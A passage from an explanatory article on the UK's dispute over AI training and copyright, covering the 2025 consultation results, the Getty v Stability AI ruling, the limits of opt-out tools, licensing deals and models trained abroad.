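The government published the consultation results in December 2025, with the progress statement that the Act required. It had received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online survey, 88% supported option 1, under which developers would always need a licence, and only 3% supported the government's own option 3.

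These figures do not measure public opinion, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to answer a consultation and Britain has far more writers and musicians than AI companies. In June Bryant had told MPs that the responses were "much more diverse" than they might presume. The responses did raise many different issues, but on the main question respondents were remarkably united against the government.

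Ministers later said that naming a preferred option had been a mistake, a plainer admission than Kyle's regret about how it had looked. On 18 March 2026, the Act's deadline, the government published its report and impact assessment and said it no longer had a preferred option.

The government had dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy, as Wishart wanted, but had not ruled it out. The dispute continued through 2026. The government responded to a petition in August, and the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote a letter on 13 October. The March statement left the law unchanged, which was option 0 and had been rejected by ministers in December 2024. The Glasgow songwriter still had no reliable way to find out whether a company had trained on her song.

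## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

By June 2025 Bryant agreed with Wishart that copyright law was clear, though he still complained that Wishart's side called it clear while asking Parliament for new law. Soon afterwards, the courts showed that one part of the existing law was unclear.

### What the law settles

Whittingdale had already answered that complaint by arguing that a clear right is little use to owners who don't know somebody has breached it. The government's March 2026 impact assessment cited a survey of visual artists in which 22% said AI developers had used their work and 63% did not know. In England and Wales, people can bring copyright claims worth up to £10,000 on the small claims track without a lawyer, but they still have to prove the copying. Even Getty Images, one of the world's largest image libraries, said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single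 AI company, and it asked governments for stronger transparency rules.

That company was Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accused it of training the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court therefore never decided whether training a model in Britain without a licence is lawful. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the judge, Joanna Smith, later had wording added to the court's order to make this clear.

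Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. It is unlawful to import an "article" into the UK for business if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, called the judgment of 4 November 2025 Britain's first on generative AI and copyright. In it, Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so an AI model can count as one. But she held that a model is an infringing copy only if it contains or reproduces a copy of somebody's work, and she found no such copies in Stable Diffusion.

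Smith allowed Getty to appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. The wording of the law gives this argument some support, because it covers an imported article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. If Getty wins, a model trained in America on unlicensed songs could be unlawful to import even if nobody can find a song in it. Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty dropped its claim about training, so the appeal cannot settle that question either.

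Whether a model infringes copyright also depends on the facts about that model. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model had memorised song lyrics, because it could output them. An AI service may also infringe copyright by giving a British user a substantial part of a song, wherever the company trained the model. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

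Wishart was right about copying in Britain, where a commercial developer needs a licence unless a narrow exception applies. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) took a similar view. It blamed unlicensed copying and secrecy, and denied that the copyright framework was outdated. But Wishart went too far in saying there was "no confusion", because the law on imported models remains unsettled. Ministers did not try to settle it in their March 2026 report and impact assessment. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) points out that neither document addresses whether AI training is lawful under UK copyright law.

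The opt-out would not have settled it either. The proposed exception covered copying for data mining and left the rules on imports alone.

### One song on many websites

If ministers had introduced the exception, a Glasgow songwriter who wanted to opt out could have listed the AI crawlers she knew about in her website's robots.txt file, and those that follow the standard would have stayed off the site.

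However, her robots.txt file covers only her own site. A fan has posted the song on a video platform, where only the platform can edit robots.txt, and another website has reprinted the lyrics. A crawler can collect both copies without disobeying her. If somebody put the song into a dataset last year, her new file has no effect on that copy.

Compliance is also voluntary. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers and switch internet addresses to get round blocks. Even if all crawlers obeyed the blocks, the songwriter would have to keep her list up to date as new ones appear. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, is working on a way to refuse all crawling for a particular purpose, such as training. In March 2026 its working group still disagreed about some uses, including AI systems looking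 up web pages to answer questions.

Website owners cannot always block a crawler for one purpose and admit it for another. If a musician blocks a crawler that a search engine relies on, people searching for her music may not find her site, and she may lose listeners and sales.

Blocking AI crawlers has become easier for some copyright owners. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, launched a service in July 2025 that blocks them by default. The impact assessment includes an estimate that 79% of leading news sites have some protection against AI scraping. Blocking suits a newspaper that publishes mainly on its own site better than a musician whose songs need to be on other people's sites.

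She could instead put the refusal in the music file itself. The file's metadata, which is information about the file that software can read, can include a request not to train on the recording. This request travels with the file when the fan uploads the song, but platforms often remove it. The Association of Photographers complained to the government that such data "is not robust, cannot be locked", and that anyone can edit it later.

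Audio recognition is more promising, because it doesn't need a label. Software compares a file's sound with a database of known recordings, so it could identify the song on the fan's page. Online platforms already use the technique to catch infringing uploads. The BPI, which represents British record companies, said the makers of the AI model Stable Audio Open had used it to remove copyright music from their training data. But it works only if the developer runs the check and the songwriter's home recording is in the database.

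A central register of opt-outs could also cover works in existing datasets if developers checked it. The European Commission has ordered a study of whether such a register is feasible.

The EU adopted its opt-out in 2019 and is still working out how people should use it. A Hamburg court has held that the copyright exception covers copying to assemble a training dataset, but the UK government found that several aspects of the law remained unclear, and a case had gone to the EU's highest court. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers that sign up promise to obey robots.txt and recognised metadata. British creators may benefit, because companies often use the same systems in every country, but the promise doesn't help them when a fan's copy of their work has no reservation attached.

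In March 2026 ministers conceded that current tools "do not support all right holders' needs" and that adoption and compliance were problems. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the science department promised a review of how creators can control their work online.

A perfect opt-out tool would have led rights holders to withdraw so many works that developers gained little, which was the problem OpenAI had raised. If opting out had stayed difficult, developers would have been free to use small creators' work, and the result would have resembled option 2, the broad exception. Ministers described both possibilities in their 2026 report but could not say which was more likely. Complete Music Update (2026), a music industry news site, doubted that the exception would be much use to AI companies either.

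Wishart's claim that the opt-out "cannot work" goes further than the evidence supports, because audio recognition might eventually make it work for commercially released music. But no existing tool would let a songwriter opt out once and be sure that the opt-out covered every copy of a song.

### Who gets paid

Wishart wanted licences, and companies have been signing them without any change in British law. Researchers at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, counted the deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers accounted for 68% of them, image collections for 14% and academic publishers for 7%. Most of the terms remain private, but the UK government collected those reported for some of the larger deals.

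| Rights holder | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI | About £40 million a year |
| Smaller news publishers | Around £4 million a year per deal |
| Wiley, an American academic publisher | $21–23 million over several deals |
| Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher | At least $10 million from one deal |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher |

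The music companies Universal and Warner also licensed music to Udio, an AI music generator, after legal disputes with it. Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, reached agreements with Udio and the AI audio company ElevenLabs. The government did not report the payments under any of these deals.

In many cases, developers are paying for material they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as private archives. Reddit, the discussion site, used to let crawlers copy its pages, but then began requiring authorisation and made major deals with OpenAI and Google. Ministers had hoped the opt-out would lead to deals like these, but Reddit controls an enormous collection and can afford to sue. A songwriter may have only one recording on the open web, which a developer can replace with another song.

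These deals vary in what they cover. In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement with OpenAI. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement that raises questions about the fair treatment of artists. A deal to display pictures is weak evidence of what photographers could earn from training.

Small businesses have had mixed results in licensing work to AI companies. The Independent Publishers' Guild said 39% of its members had agreed licences or were negotiating them, but the Association of Independent Music said only a few smaller AI developers had approached independent labels. Both statements come from responses to the consultation in early 2025. Groups representing individual creators said their members could not get licences at all.

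Even a large licensing payment can leave each creator with little when many share it. If a developer paid £100 million a year for 50 million songs and the money were divided equally, each song would earn £2 a year. HarperCollins authors received far more, $2,500 a book, but the publisher was licensing selected titles and had asked for the authors' consent. If a record label owns a songwriter's recording, her share depends on her contract. The Council of Music Makers wants companies to get explicit consent from creators rather than rely on general terms in old agreements.

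AI developers may be able to pay more for training data. Worldwide sales of this data were about 1% of total investment in AI in 2024, according to the impact assessment. This suggests that licence fees are not yet one of the industry's main costs, though it doesn't establish what a song is worth.

Collective licensing would give small creators a better chance of being paid. British collecting societies already represent more than 600,000 rights holders and paid them over £2.5 billion in 2024–25. In March 2026 the Copyright Licensing Agency was developing a collective licence for generative AI training with two organisations that represent authors and publishers. Apart from Merlin's agreements, no such licence was yet available in Britain. The BPI warned that collective deals for recordings would bring in only a fraction of what labels could get by negotiating directly. That difference matters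 more to a label with a large catalogue than to a creator whom no developer would approach.

The law also allows extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society licenses the work of people who have not joined it unless they opt out. No society was running such a scheme in Britain in March 2026. Extended licensing shares a weakness with the government's proposal, because a songwriter who never hears of it cannot opt out, but it does require the developer to pay for a licence.

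Ministers decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. They promised a working group on licensing for independent creators and smaller organisations, and began piloting the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material, with 12 public institutions. The Lords committee warned against relying on the exchange and urged the government to explore ways to get money to individuals. The evidence so far supports Wishart's belief that AI companies will pay for creative work, but gives much less support to the hope that a licensing rule alone would get songwriters paid.

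### Models trained abroad

Developers argued that strict copyright rules would drive AI out of Britain, but little training of frontier models (the most capable ones) still happens there. Officials wrote in the impact assessment that they knew of none in UK data centres. British companies produced about 11% of notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

Copyright may have contributed to this decline, because developers believe American law gives them more freedom, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. British law became slightly looser over those years because of the 2014 research exception. Officials also mentioned energy costs and the availability of computing power. Under the same law, the wider British AI sector more than doubled its output in a year, to £12 billion in 2024.

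A survey of AI start-ups found that about one in three were considering a move abroad. More than 25% cited better funding and access to a larger market, the main reasons, while just over 10% cited regulation. In official business surveys, only about 1% of firms said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

Companies that train their models abroad and sell in Britain are a harder problem. Suppose a company trains a music generator on the Glasgow song in Virginia, where American law governs the copying. It keeps the model on its American servers, and a customer in Glasgow uses it through a web browser. Under the Getty ruling, the company has not imported the model, because nobody in Britain can download it. If the song the customer generates does not reproduce a substantial part of the original, the songwriter probably has no claim under British copyright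 law at any stage.

Option 1 would have closed this gap, because it also covered models trained abroad. Wishart had supported something similar in the first Kidron clauses, which applied to companies wherever they were based. Such a rule goes much further than keeping the present law for copying in Britain, and carries a greater economic risk, because companies might keep their models off the British market, as ministers feared in 2024.

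Some evidence supports that fear. Meta held back one of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But officials had seen no withdrawals from the EU in response to its new transparency rules. Those rules are lighter than a duty to license everything, so they are an imperfect test.

A withdrawal could hurt many people besides AI developers. Estimates based on work by the OECD suggest that AI use across the economy could add £55–140 billion to British output in 2030. Officials did not estimate how much of that gain option 1 would put at risk. They gave no monetary estimate of the costs and benefits of any of the four options, and could not compare the likely price of licences with what AI companies earn in Britain.

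The Lords committee thought the evidence was good enough to choose a policy direction. It said that giving up creative strength for "speculative AI gains" would be "a poor bet". It wanted ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out, require developers by law to disclose their training data, and build a market in which companies license work before using it. It also wanted Britain to develop its own models, with training data open to scrutiny.

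To support this, the committee compared the £124 billion that the creative industries contributed in 2023 with the AI sector's £11.8 billion in 2024. These totals overlap because the creative industries figure includes software and computer services, a category that covers many AI companies. Software and computer services made up £62 billion of the government's more recent creative industries figure of £146 billion. The other £84 billion is still far more than the AI sector's contribution, but the comparison cannot show how much either side would gain or lose from a change in the law.

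Developers replied that refusing an exception would not protect songwriters. The Startup Coalition said AI models "will still be trained on UK data" whether or not owners opted out, and that only the economic benefit would go elsewhere. This is a strong reason to doubt that British law can stop training in America, but it supports the opt-out less well, because a large company that can already train models there has little reason to move that work to Britain.

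Smaller British firms have a better case. Many fine-tune an existing model, training it further on specialist material for a particular job. These firms are less able to move the work overseas, so British copyright law affects them more. In research Microsoft commissioned from Public First, 19% of British firms said they did some form of data mining, and 74% of those called access to outside data essential. Officials admitted they needed more evidence on how copyright affects fine-tuning.

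Industry estimates of the benefits of an exception don't supply the missing evidence. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) describes a review of three reports from supporters of an exception. The reviewers objected that the modelling treated copyright as the main limit on AI growth, left out the effect on the creative industries and ignored the growing market for licences. The Copyright Agency collects licence fees for creators in Australia, so it has an interest too, but an estimate of national gain is seriously flawed if it leaves out one side's losses.

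The effect of a British exception depends heavily on the American courts, where copyright owners had reportedly brought more than 70 cases against AI companies by March 2026. If the developers win, they can keep training in America and a British exception may change little. If they lose, more of them will need licences, and Britain could attract some of their training by offering an exception. British creators would then lose more income from the exception, because they would miss out on licence fees that developers had just become willing to pay.
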